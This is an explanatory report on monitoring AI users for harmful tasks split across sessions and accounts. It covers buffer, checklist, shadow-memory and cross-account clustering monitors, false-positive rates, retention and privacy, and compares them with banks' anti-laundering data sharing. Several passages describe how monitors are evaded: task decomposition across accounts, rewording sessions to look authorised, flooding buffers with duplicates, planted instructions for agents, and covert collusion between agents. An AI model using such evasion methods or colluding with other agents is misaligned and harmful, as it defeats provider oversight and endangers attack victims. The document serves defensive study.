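A 10% false-positive rate is still far too high for automatic bans. If 1 user in 10,000 is running a scheme, this monitor would flag more than 1,000 innocent users for each scheme it caught. A provider could use it to decide which conversations a more expensive monitor should read, but would need much better evidence before closing an account.

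The monitor was also bad at telling when the harm began. Pramod and colleagues marked the stretch of each conversation from the agent's first harmful step to the completion of the goal. At best, the monitor's first flag fell within that stretch in 17% of harmful tasks. Most of the misses were flags that came too early, many of them on the user's message just before the agent's first harmful step. A monitor that read the same conversation but judged only the agent's actions did so in 43%. An early flag may justify watching an account more closely, but it is a weak reason to interrupt someone's work.

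Giving a monitor more to read does not always help. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the same attacks from three kinds of record. The test included 26 attacks, each spread over many sessions, and 14 innocent cases chosen to look suspicious. Azarafrooz then had another model reword the most suspicious sessions to resemble authorised work, and ran the test again.

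| What the monitor read | Original attacks caught | Reworded attacks caught | Suspicious-looking innocent cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| The full record | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| A buffer of 50 items | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

The monitor with the full record missed half of the reworded attacks, even though it had all the evidence and the longest record took up less than 15% of what the model could read at once. Azarafrooz attributes this partly to dilution, since a few odd sessions among dozens of apparently approved ones look like normal, untidy work. The buffer removed much of that material, which also made innocent cases look less alarming.

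These numbers are small, so each innocent case changes the false alarm rate by seven percentage points. Azarafrooz works for a company, Intrinsec AI, and some of the attacks involved instructions planted for an agent to find, not one user dividing a task. The result supports using a buffer rather than a full record, but 3 false alarms in 14 innocent cases is still a lot.

Isak and Dressman changed what the monitor stores. Their monitor, Magnet, records what each user has obtained and ignores the reasons the user gave. Experts first list the components of each known kind of misuse. After every session, a model reads the AI's answers and ticks off any components they contain. The monitor flags a user who has obtained enough of the components on any one list.

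On 336 test histories, a monitor that judged each session separately had a recall of 44.6%. Adding a buffer of the 20 most suspicious messages raised this to 72%, and Magnet reached 75%. Keeping a memory across sessions therefore improved recall much more than replacing the buffer with Magnet's list did.

Magnet's advantage was clearer when an attacker flooded the record with copies of one session. With 25 copies, the buffer's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. Each copy takes up a place in the buffer but adds nothing to Magnet's list. With fewer copies, though, the buffer's recall went up and down, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

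Innocent padding made little difference to any of the three monitors, unlike in the 2025 experiment. One likely reason is that many of the innocent conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, whereas the innocent requests in 2025 were much closer in subject to the harmful ones.

Magnet's precision was about 95% on a balanced test of 336 histories. If half of those were harmful, it flagged about 4% of the innocent ones. If only 1 in 10,000 real users were pursuing a harmful scheme, it would flag nearly 500 innocent users for each scheme it caught. Its ticks also never expire, so an honest programmer who uses an AI system every day for years might complete a list. And it can recognise only the kinds of misuse that experts have written down.

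A monitor can also keep running notes. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write down, after each step of a task, whatever might matter for security, and to check the agent's next action against those notes. The monitor cut the success rate of attacks from 100% to 8.3%, and the agent still completed 17 of the 18 innocent tasks. It used about 7,000 extra tokens (pieces of words) per task, compared with 12,900 for a version that reread the full record.

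Before training, the same design had perfect recall but was useless, because it stopped every innocent task as well as every attack. This is a good reason to distrust any detection figure that comes without a false-positive rate. The test covered only single tasks, in which attacks averaged between three and four steps, so it doesn't show whether notes would work over a customer's whole history.

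### When one account is not one person

All monitors that follow users across sessions depend on linking each user's sessions. Brown and colleagues assume that the provider can trace every request to a single user. Isak and Dressman make the same assumption and leave attackers with several accounts to future work. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that the good results for stateful monitors come from tests in which the monitor can see the attacker's whole history. When an attacker uses several accounts, the monitor can't see all of it.

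Brown and colleagues give three reasons why an attacker might not easily escape detection by switching accounts. New accounts take time and money to set up, especially if each needs its own means of payment. Switching between them may itself create a pattern that the provider can notice. Providers could also make disposable accounts harder to get through stronger checks on identity or payment, much as the law requires banks to establish who their customers are. The researchers cite the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, the American customer identification rules that followed in 2003, and the European Union's money-laundering directive of 2015, but they do not design such a system for AI companies.

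They also mention the espionage campaign as evidence that banning accounts can work. This evidence is limited because Anthropic did not say how the hackers had spread their requests across accounts, and the bans came after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

Banks' experience suggests that identity checks would stop careless attackers more than determined ones. An identity check shows who opened an account, but not who is giving the instructions. The people who bought cheques for Ratzlaf, and those who lent their names to companies in the Russian Laundromat, could probably have shown genuine documents. Attackers can also steal AI accounts.

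An imperfect check can still be useful. If every account needs a different real person, an organiser who wants 50 accounts has to recruit 50 people or steal 50 identities, and any of those people might talk or complain. Isak and Dressman suggest also looking at payment methods, devices and internet addresses, which are harder to multiply than usernames. But families share devices, and everyone in a university library may share an internet address, so these clues can also link people who have nothing to do with each other.

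A shared account creates the same problem even if the provider makes no mistake. Suppose that 1 innocent request in 100 looks suspicious. A person who makes 400 requests will have about 4 such requests in a buffer that holds 30. A company whose staff make 40,000 requests through one account will have about 400, far more than the buffer holds. The second model will then receive 30 of the company's most suspicious-looking requests as if one person had made them. A provider would have to treat business accounts differently, perhaps by asking the company to label each employee's requests, and would then depend on the company to label them honestly.

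Identity checks also burden people who have done nothing wrong. Someone may want to ask an AI system about an illness, a debt or a violent partner without giving a name, and some people have no suitable documents. A provider could limit the checks to the few services that would help an attacker most, such as an agent that can probe other people's computers. Most users would then avoid the checks, but an organiser could still send the harmless-looking parts through ordinary accounts.

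A provider's checks also don't cover what a customer does with a competitor's model or a privately run one. Instead of proving who is behind each account, a provider can look among its own accounts for ones whose requests fit together, as Brown and colleagues tried to do in 2026.

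## An experiment with a monitor that compares many accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor to catch schemes divided among several accounts. It looks for related requests across all of a provider's users. They published the results in May 2026.

The researchers first tested a standard monitor, which judges one conversation at a time. When they spread a harmful task over separate accounts, the monitor caught it only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

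### How the monitor finds related requests

No provider could afford to have a capable model read all its users' conversations side by side. The new monitor does something cheap to every request and something expensive to very few:

1. It scores each request for how suspicious it looks.
2. It turns the request into a vector, a long list of numbers. Requests about similar things get similar vectors.
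3. It compares the vector with the centres of existing clusters, which are groups of similar requests, and assigns the request to the nearest one.
4. It stores the suspicious requests in each cluster, whichever accounts they came from.
5. When the highest scores in a cluster pass a threshold, a stronger model, the judge, reads the stored requests together and decides whether to allow the current one.

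Suppose three new accounts each ask for help with a different check on the same company's server. Each request might get a middling score, too low for a provider to act on. But because the requests are similar, they will probably end up in the same cluster, where the judge can detect that they share a target.

Clusters also greatly reduce computation. If a provider has stored a million requests in 1,000 clusters, the monitor can compare a new request with the 1,000 cluster centres instead of all the earlier requests. Comparing every pair of stored requests would take about 500 billion comparisons. Few clusters became suspicious enough to need the judge, so about 99% of user traffic had negligible extra delay.

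The judge gets a summary of the cluster and its most suspicious extracts, each labelled with a score and a session number. Its instructions are to give more weight to related steps in different sessions than to repetition within one, and not to block people merely for mentioning vulnerabilities or security exercises. They also include a warning that the policy is deliberately cautious and can block legitimate defensive work.

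### What the monitor caught

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated data-centre traffic. They measured recall by campaign, meaning one attack with all its parts, and false positives by innocent conversation.

| Innocent conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Innocent conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
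| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |

In the harder test, comparing accounts helped the monitor catch about 11 more campaigns in every 100 without flagging any additional innocent conversations. That is a useful gain, but the monitor still missed a third of the campaigns. The researchers say its advantage narrows as innocent traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show this clearly because the two tests used different false-positive rates.

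The new monitor also caught attacks earlier. With 100 innocent conversations for each harmful one, and a lower threshold than in the table, it caught 85% of campaigns, with a measured delay of 25.4 harmful steps. A standard monitor caught 68.3%, with a delay of 37.2 steps. The researchers counted a missed campaign as a delay lasting the whole attack, so part of the improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns.

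At the lower threshold, the monitor flagged 4.30% of innocent conversations. The standard monitor would have had to flag 9.01% of them to catch as many campaigns.

### Two months of attempts to defeat it

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attacks, using 1,159 user IDs. They could see how suspicious the monitor rated each request and which cluster it was assigned to, which real attackers normally can't.

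The researchers found two weaknesses in the monitor. Changes in wording could scatter related requests across neighbouring clusters, which delayed the judge's review, and ambiguous requests could stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false alarms. In response, they had the monitor consider several related clusters at once, remove duplicates and send the judge only the most suspicious items.

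The monitor caught 82% of the sessions where testers tried to mislead the judge with fake approvals and similar tricks. It also caught all 29 sessions where they divided a task within one conversation. These figures are hard to interpret without a false-positive rate for the same exercise.

More surprisingly, the monitor also helped against ordinary attempts to bypass a model's safeguards with prompts. Attackers reuse variants of the same trick, even when they switch accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, but adding more history from a single conversation stopped helping fairly early.

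Brown, Bhargav and colleagues say they have not solved the problem. An attacker who works very hard to disguise the fragments can still hide evidence and complete part of a task. The method needs the fragments to leave repeated, related traces, and it works much better if the provider can first filter out most of the innocent traffic.

### How many flags would be wrong

A false-positive rate of 1.47% means 14,700 wrong flags for every million innocent conversations. The experiment had 10,000 harmful conversations for every million innocent ones, a far higher rate than that of real misuse.

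The table below shows how the monitor's precision changes as misuse gets rarer, if the monitor catches 65.8% of harmful conversations. The table is only a rough guide, because the experiment counted campaigns rather than conversations, and recall would probably fall as innocent traffic grew.

| Harmful conversations per million innocent ones | Caught | Innocent ones flagged | Share of flags that are right |
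|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6,580 | 14,700 | 31% |
| 100 | 66 | 14,700 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 7 | 14,700 | 0.04% |

In the middle row, the monitor flags more than 220 innocent conversations for each harmful one it catches.

The rate is also per conversation, and many people have a lot of them. If false alarms were random, someone who had 100 conversations would have a 77% chance of triggering at least one. In practice, they would fall mostly on people whose work resembles an attack. Security testers, for example, might set off the monitor every week, while most other users never would.

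### When strangers resemble each other

The monitor links accounts whose requests are similar, but innocent people make similar requests too. Suppose 200 students take the same online security course and ask an AI system about the same practice exercise. Their requests will go into one cluster, and the judge will find related steps in many different sessions, which it is instructed to treat as strong evidence of organised misuse. This is the same linking error as in the earlier calculation with twelve unrelated people.

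Researchers who look for coordinated accounts on social media have the same difficulty. Two unrelated accounts may share the same popular story, and very active accounts will overlap by chance. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate how similar two accounts would be without coordination, given how active they are and how popular the shared items are. They count only similarity beyond that as evidence, and combine it across several kinds of behaviour. On nine datasets from known influence operations, with over 152,000 accounts in total, combining the evidence improved detection, though results varied between operations.

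An AI provider could do something similar by giving little weight to similarities that thousands of users share. Accounts asking the same question from a popular course would then count for almost nothing, while three new accounts asking about the same obscure server would count for a lot.

Grouping by similarity doesn't help when the parts of a scheme differ. Ratzlaf's cheques would all have gone into one cluster, but the bribed official's cash deposit, company registration and house purchase would probably have gone into three, so the judge would not have seen them together.

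A provider can also link accounts without comparing what their users write. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using its models' answers to train their own, a practice called distillation. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, MiniMax of data copying, distillation attacks*, the campaigns involved 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. In one campaign, shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and coordinated timing exposed the accounts.

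Later that year, Anthropic attributed a larger campaign of more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly three million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each, whereas a scheme that needs only a dozen requests has no such volume to detect.

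Linking accounts by payments and connections also reduces users' privacy. Anthropic said it had traced the February campaigns to particular companies partly through internet addresses and data about the requests. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* quotes a social media user who took this to mean that Anthropic could identify its anonymous users fairly easily.

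### Judging fragments that are already together

The cross-account monitor has to find the fragments of a scheme and then recognise the scheme they form. The benchmark by Azarafrooz, with its 26 reworded attacks, mostly tests recognition, because the monitor does not have to search a data centre's traffic for the fragments. Each test case gives it one set of sessions, about 25 on average, with the attack's fragments mixed in among innocent ones.

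Even this easier task was difficult. A second model produced the reworded attacks by softening each suspicious session until the judge that read single sessions no longer flagged it, or six attempts had failed. It succeeded with 90 of 113 sessions. That judge then flagged no sessions in 12 of the 26 attacks. Given the full record, the same judge model detected only five of those 12.

The second model had to leave concrete details such as file names and web addresses unchanged, so the evidence connecting the sessions remained, but the judge still accepted the new explanations. A provider might do better to link requests by their targets, which are harder for an attacker to change than the wording.

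Between them, the three monitors in the benchmark caught 21 of the 26 reworded attacks. One of the five they all missed involved agents that colluded without saying so. Azarafrooz thinks no buffer of user messages could reveal that kind of coordination.

In some of the innocent cases, two agents were each given a partial instruction, and the two instructions looked like a plot only when put together. There would be many such coincidences in a cross-account monitor's data, because it compares far more people.

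Azarafrooz warns that the data are synthetic and that all the models came from one company. The experiment by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues was much larger, but its traffic was simulated too. Neither experiment shows how often a monitor would be right about a real provider's users.

### What a flag should lead to

If fewer than one flag in 200 is correct, a provider cannot reasonably ban everyone its monitor flags. It could refuse the one request, which would cause an honest user some annoyance, or ask for proof of permission before letting an agent touch someone else's system. It could also have people review the evidence. Every million innocent conversations would produce 14,700 flags, and at five minutes each, reviewing them would take 1,225 hours, or about 150 working days, so most providers would want another automatic check first.

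A flag based on a cluster also gives little information about most of the accounts in it. The judge decides whether to allow the current request, using evidence that may come from strangers. If the judge is right, the provider has good reason to investigate the other accounts, but some will belong to people who happened to ask about the same thing.

It is hard for a user to appeal a block based on what 14 other people wrote. He can explain his own words, but he can't see their conversations, and the provider can't show him without exposing those people.

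The AI companies differ over who should see a flag. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that sends flags directly to business customers, whose staff confirm misuse or clear false alarms. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers must now find the staff to do this.

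Telling the customer about a flag works well if a criminal has stolen the customer's access key or an employee is misusing its account, because the customer wants to know and can recognise its own legitimate work. But if the customer is the organiser, the flag would reveal that the monitor had noticed something.

In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a scheme in which the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI learns only its category and severity. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against an account. Customers who want to appeal can choose to share the conversations. An honest customer will often have reason to share them, but may be unable to if they contain a patient's records or a client's secrets.

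### The privacy cost of comparing users

A monitor can compare today's request with last week's only if the provider has kept something from last week. Many businesses had zero data retention agreements, under which AI companies kept nothing. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering these agreements for its most capable models and began keeping all requests and answers for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* says the company made the change because some attacks become visible only across many requests, and cites the espionage campaign as an example.

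Under the policy, employees could see a conversation only if it was flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read the conversations with software that prevented copying, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep it.

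Some customers still objected. Palantir pressed for an irrevocable promise of zero retention, and Nvidia kept Anthropic's models away from its more sensitive work, according to Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that a large American utility cancelled a trial when Anthropic would not make such a promise. Besides misuse monitoring, some of these companies worried that AI companies would train models on their data, which Anthropic and OpenAI say they do not do without permission.

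Security specialists quoted by Global Security Mag disagreed. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security compared the dispute to early fears about cloud computing and said that keeping logs is basic to security. Steven Swift of Suzu Labs thought adequate safeguards were practically impossible without them. Donald McFarlane of Xcape argued that a company holding someone else's data is like a person looking after someone else's property, and should use it only for the agreed purpose.

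McFarlane's principle allows monitoring that a customer agrees to, but it counts against keeping data longer than the purpose requires. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic has not argued for 30 days in particular. A longer period would catch slower schemes. If the twelve fragments in the earlier calculation came a week apart, any 30-day window would contain no more than five of them, and the probability of a scheme would be about 0.3% instead of 29%. A longer period would also expose more of everyone's conversations to theft, court orders and curious employees.

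The best argument for comparing users is that the victims of an attack have privacy too. One successful break-in at a hospital can expose more private information than a program does by sorting millions of requests that nobody reads. The argument is strongest for agents that can act on other people's computers. The judge in the experiment looked only for cyber misuse, and a provider could similarly compare only requests about computer security, leaving out conversations about illness or divorce.

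Existing methods for studying conversations privately are poorly suited to catching schemes. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) groups similar conversations to show how people use the company's models. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Clio removes personal details, has a model check its summaries for private information, and discards clusters with few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations. Discarding small clusters protects individuals, but it would also remove a scheme of twelve requests from three accounts.

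Encryption might reduce the conflict. In the 2026 talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that a provider can run safety checks without giving its staff routine access to the conversations. One tool is confidential computing, in which special hardware processes data that the machine's operator cannot read. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties.

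By late 2026 businesses had regained much of their privacy. OpenAI had promised enterprise customers that it would keep offering zero retention, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that Anthropic's enterprise customers could now keep their requests and answers on their own servers. People on Anthropic's consumer plans had never had zero retention. Companies that could threaten to leave got better terms than individuals, who are at least as likely to tell an AI system something private.

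Customer-held storage may also weaken the comparison that retention was meant to allow. Automated checks can still search one company's stored conversations for patterns across its accounts. It is unclear from Anthropic's and OpenAI's announcements whether the checks will also compare different customers' conversations. If they don't, an organiser who uses three companies' accounts will leave part of the scheme in each company's storage, and the provider will be no more able to connect the parts than three separate banks would be.

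## Pooling information between institutions: banks and AI companies

A bank or an AI company has to share information with its competitors to find the parts of a scheme that went to them. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, has run two experiments on how much sharing would help.

### An experiment with six invented countries

BIS's *Project Aurora* (2023) compared how many money launderers banks can detect alone with how many they could detect by pooling payment data. It simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and companies, who used 29 financial institutions in six countries, with a statistical model that imitated patterns in real payments. Because the data was simulated, the researchers knew who every launderer was. Each record gave the payer, payee, amount, time, payment method, institutions and countries.

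The researchers then hid laundering schemes in the data. Some split cash into deposits below a reporting threshold. In others, money left one account, spread through layers of accounts at different banks, and came together again at the end. The researchers deducted a little at each layer to represent the fees of people who lent their accounts. No scheme lasted more than 14 days.

The researchers ran detection software on each institution's data separately, on each country's data, and on all six countries' data together. The simplest software applied fixed rules, as many banks do. The best was a graph neural network, a machine-learning model that treats accounts as points and payments as lines between them, so it can learn the pattern of payments in a scheme.

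Fixed rules, applied by each institution to its own data, caught at most 25% of the launderers. The graph neural network caught about 80% when it had data from all six countries. BIS's summary says that pooling can improve detection by up to three times, but this compares fixed rules on separate data with machine learning on pooled data. Institutions that switched to machine learning without sharing data caught more than twice as many launderers as the rules did, so roughly half of the improvement needed no sharing.

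The same is true of false alarms. Most of the machine-learning models trained on labelled examples produced about 40% fewer false alarms than the rules when each institution worked alone, and about 75% fewer when using a whole country's data.

Pooling information also let institutions see how the launderers were connected. A single institution could find some of the accounts in a scheme but not the network they belonged to. Investigators need the network to reach the organiser, because the accounts that are easiest to find may belong to people who only lent their names.

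### Sharing data without exposing customers

Banks can't simply share all their customers' payment records with each other. The researchers first tried homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Encrypting everything made the data too large to process, so they encrypted only the details that identified people and added random noise to the rest.

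They also tried federated learning, in which each bank trains a shared model on its own records and passes on only the changes to the model.

| Arrangement | Launderers caught | Fewer false alarms than fixed rules at single banks |
|---|---|---|
| Each country pools its banks' data | About 60% | Close to 80% |
| All countries pool their data | About 75% | 80% |
| Each country pools its data, and the countries train a model together | 70% | Over 75% |
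| Nobody pools data, but the banks train a model together | Slightly under 70% | 40% |

These figures are rough. Elsewhere BIS says that the last two arrangements caught only about twice as many launderers as the fixed rules, which would be nearer 50% of them.

Federated learning, the last arrangement, protects privacy best but helps least against a divided scheme. Each bank learns what laundering has looked like at other banks but still examines only its own payments. A bank with four of twelve weak clues may get better at judging those four, but it won't see the other eight.

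None of these methods guarantees anonymity. Someone with the decryption key can identify the customers, outside information may reveal which customers the noisy data describes, and an attacker might reconstruct records from the changes to a shared model. A central pool would also attract hackers and corrupt insiders.

### What invented data cannot show

The researchers designed the schemes that the software had to find, so a high score partly means the software learned the researchers' own patterns. They also assumed that laundering methods stay the same over time and that every institution keeps complete records in the same format. Real organisers change their methods when banks start closing accounts. The Russian Laundromat ran for more than three years and disguised payments as trade, whereas Aurora's schemes lasted two weeks at most and its records contained no invoices.

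The reduction in false alarms is also hard to interpret without knowing the original number. If a bank's rules flag 100 innocent customers for every launderer, an 80% reduction still leaves 20. BIS called for large trials with real data, run alongside banks' existing systems.

*Project Hertha*, a joint study by the BIS and the Bank of England published in June 2025, gives a better estimate of what outside information adds, because it compared equivalent software with and without that information. The study used invented data modelled on the UK, covering 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions over a year. The researchers added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten kinds.

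The outside information came from a payment system, the network that carries transfers between banks. The system had only the time, amount and purpose of each payment, along with coded identities for the two parties. It gave the banks a risk score for each account.

| | Illicit accounts found |
|---|---|
| Payment system alone | 39% |
| Banks alone | 44% |
| Banks using the payment system's scores | 49% |

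BIS describes the improvement as 12%, which is correct in relative terms and equals five percentage points. The scores helped more with schemes that used many accounts at different banks, and with kinds of scheme that were absent from the software's training data, where the share found rose from 33% to 41%.

Hertha does not contradict Aurora, since the banks in Hertha received scores rather than each other's records. Hertha also left out business accounts, which the Laundromat depended on, and experts had again designed the crimes. Still, the gain from outside warnings for a bank with good software is probably closer to five points than to a threefold improvement.

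Banks did best when they combined the payment system's scores with other evidence and learned from past investigations when to trust the scores. They did worse when they relied on the scores alone. Software that flagged unusual behaviour, with no past cases to learn from, found only 6% of illicit accounts. A shared system therefore needs banks to report how their investigations turned out.

Singapore has begun a trial with real data. In May 2026 its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), announced that it would use data from five banks to train software to detect scams, according to The Business Times' *MAS partners banking industry to tap AI, machine learning*. Codes replace the account numbers, and only the bank that supplied an account's data can identify its holder. The trial can show whether the software works with untidy records and against real criminals, though nobody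 will know how many scams the software missed.

### What American banks may tell each other

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets banks and other financial institutions share information about suspected money laundering or terrorism, and protects them from liability for doing so. They must register first, and sharing is voluntary.

More than 7,200 institutions were registered in fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They mentioned section 314(b) in over 65,480 suspicious activity reports, about 1.4% of the 4.8 million filed that year. Two years earlier, just over 26,400 reports mentioned it, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024). Use has therefore more than doubled, even though the number of registered institutions has fallen from 7,790.

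In June 2026 FinCEN issued guidance to encourage more information sharing. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud*, a bank may share information because it suspects fraud, even if it hasn't identified any laundered money. It can do so while the activity is ongoing, and with a bank that has no known connection to the customer. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's examples of what banks may share include security camera footage, internet addresses and signs that several accounts use the same identifying details.

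A bank still may not reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report, although banks can discuss one that they are filing together.

The guidance interprets the existing law without changing it. In American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*, former bank regulator Daniel Stipano points out that the statute's protection covers money laundering, not fraud, and that no court has tested FinCEN's broader reading. A later administration could also withdraw the guidance, so banks want Congress to put the protection into law.

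Section 314(b) would have helped somewhat against Ratzlaf. Today, the banks where he and his wife cancelled their purchases could warn others in town within minutes. But the banks that sold them a single cheque had little reason to contact anyone, because sharing under section 314(b) starts with a suspicion, and one piece of a well-divided scheme may not look suspicious.

The government can search much more widely. Under section 314(a) of the same Act, police and other agencies can ask financial institutions, through FinCEN, whether they have records of a suspect's accounts or transactions. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN handled 1,065 such requests about 6,883 people and companies. Institutions returned 64,259 positive responses, about nine per suspect. This is a powerful way to collect the fragments of a scheme, but the authorities must first identify a suspect.

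### Singapore's platform for six banks

In April 2024 Singapore launched COSMIC, a central platform on which six large banks can exchange information about customers. It initially covered three risks: the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and payments that support weapons of mass destruction. A bank may share a customer's information only if the customer's profile or behaviour shows warning signs that the Monetary Authority of Singapore describes as objectively defined. Sharing was voluntary at first.

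Sun (2026), in *S’pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed*, reports that in its first year COSMIC led banks to close more than 1,150 suspicious accounts and helped to detect two suspicious networks. The networks are better evidence than the closures that the platform can piece together divided schemes. The closures show that the banks acted on what they learned, but not how many account holders had done anything wrong.

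The authorities can also involve several banks in a particular case. *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026), by FATF, the international body that sets standards against money laundering, describes a trading company that invented shipments and defrauded 16 financial institutions of more than $469 million. In 2019 one bank reported its suspicions to the police, who then shared information with other banks, and those banks filed their own reports. The company's former chief financial officer was later sentenced to 20 years in prison.

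Each lender had seen loans to a trading company, much as O.P.M. Leasing's lenders had seen loans backed by leases. One lender's suspicion gave the others a reason to recheck their files. The police could prompt this review because they had the power to approach all the lenders, whereas the lenders might not have known about one another.

COSMIC covers only some of the gatekeepers that a large scheme needs. In 2023 Singapore's police arrested ten foreigners and seized assets worth about S$3 billion. The regulator later penalised nine financial institutions over the case, and the authorities also acted against law firms and property agents. Adam Maniam, a lawyer quoted in Singapore Law Watch's *New digital platform allowing banks to exchange information on suspicious customers launched*, said that the platform might also be less helpful with cross-border transactions.

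MAS plans to extend information sharing to more banks and more kinds of crime within two years. Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS will weigh this expansion against customers' confidentiality and the risk that banks will drop customers unnecessarily.

### Joint monitoring in the Netherlands and the EU's partnerships

Five Dutch banks took an approach closer to Aurora's in 2020, when they set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands to search their business customers' pooled payments for suspicious patterns. The system used codes in place of customers' names. The banks could include a customer's payments without suspecting the customer, so the system could in principle find a scheme whose parts all looked innocent.

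Privacy law was an obstacle to expanding the project. The Dutch government proposed legislation to give joint monitoring a firmer legal basis, but in 2022 the country's data protection authority warned that this would lead to mass surveillance of people's payments. In 2024 the banks decided to wind the project down because a new EU regulation on money laundering allowed little joint monitoring of everyone's payments.

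From July 2027 the same regulation will allow banks and other businesses with money-laundering duties to form partnerships for sharing information. Members must notify their supervisors and assess the effect on privacy before they begin. They may share information mainly about customers who present, or might present, a higher risk. This protects ordinary customers much more than the Dutch system did, but it has the same weakness as section 314(b) and COSMIC, because a bank must first have some reason to single out a customer.

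### How one suspicion can close every account

A customer whom one bank wrongly turns away can usually try another, but information sharing between banks can take away that second chance. Suppose a bank wrongly rejects 1 in 50 honest applicants. If six banks made their mistakes independently, all six would reject only about 1 honest applicant in 15.6 billion. If the first bank shares its suspicion and the other five follow it, all six reject 1 in 50. Real banks' mistakes already overlap because the banks use similar rules, but sharing makes them overlap far more.

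Repeated warnings can also look like new evidence. If one bank warns another about a customer, the second might close the customer's account in response, and the first might then treat the closure as confirmation. A third bank would see two banks that distrust the customer, although there is still only one original clue.

American banks may use shared information when they decide whether to open or keep an account, according to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)*. But BIS says that fear of penalties leads banks to report too much and to drop customers who might cause trouble. A bank may face a large fine for keeping a criminal but loses some business if it drops an honest customer. The honest customer may not be able to correct the mistake, because a bank can't reveal that it has filed a report.

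Some rules are meant to prevent this. The Edge Singapore quotes advice that a bank should not end a relationship solely because of information from COSMIC, even if the customer is on the platform's watchlist. The EU regulation will require a bank to assess a partner's information itself before using it to refuse a customer. In America, a bank that receives a request for information under section 314(b) does not have to file a suspicious activity report solely because of that request, according to Compliance Alliance's *Heard it Through the FI Portal*.

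Such rules work best if banks share facts instead of conclusions. If a bank says that a customer cancelled a purchase when told about a report, the next bank can check this and the customer can explain it, which is harder if the bank says only that it considers the customer suspicious. Banks should also say where the information came from and when, so that others do not count it twice and can delete it if it proves wrong.

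### What AI companies share

Researchers have shown that a user can divide a harmful task among models from different developers, including open-weight models, which people can download and run unmonitored.

AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, warn each other partly by publishing reports on misuse they have disrupted. Other companies can learn how an operation worked and look for the same methods, but the reports may come late. Anthropic's report of September 2026 included operations it had disrupted up to nine months earlier. Public reports may also leave out details that would help another company find the same people, as critics said of Anthropic's first account of the 2025 espionage campaign.

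Companies can share such details privately. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats, and capabilities that cause concern. Under such an agreement, one company can tell the others about a new way to get past safeguards, which is useful but falls far short of comparing accounts.

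Anthropic privately shared technical traces of the attackers behind the espionage campaign with other organisations, which could then search their own records for them. Like the lenders in Singapore, these organisations had a reason to look because someone else had already become suspicious. But Anthropic had detected the campaign from its own traffic, so the case doesn't show that sharing can find a scheme that no single company has noticed.

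### A weaker legal footing than banks have

| | American banks | AI companies in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report suspected misuse | Covers many kinds of crime | Covers a few kinds of misuse or incident |
| Central authority that receives reports | FinCEN | None for misuse in general |
| Protection when companies share information | Section 314(b) | Mainly for information about cyberattacks |

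American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national centre, which passes the reports to the police. If the same person uploads such material to two services, the centre can connect the two companies' reports. No similar body receives reports about people who seem to be using AI to plan a fraud or a break-in. Some newer laws require AI developers to report serious safety incidents, but one user's strange request would rarely count as one.

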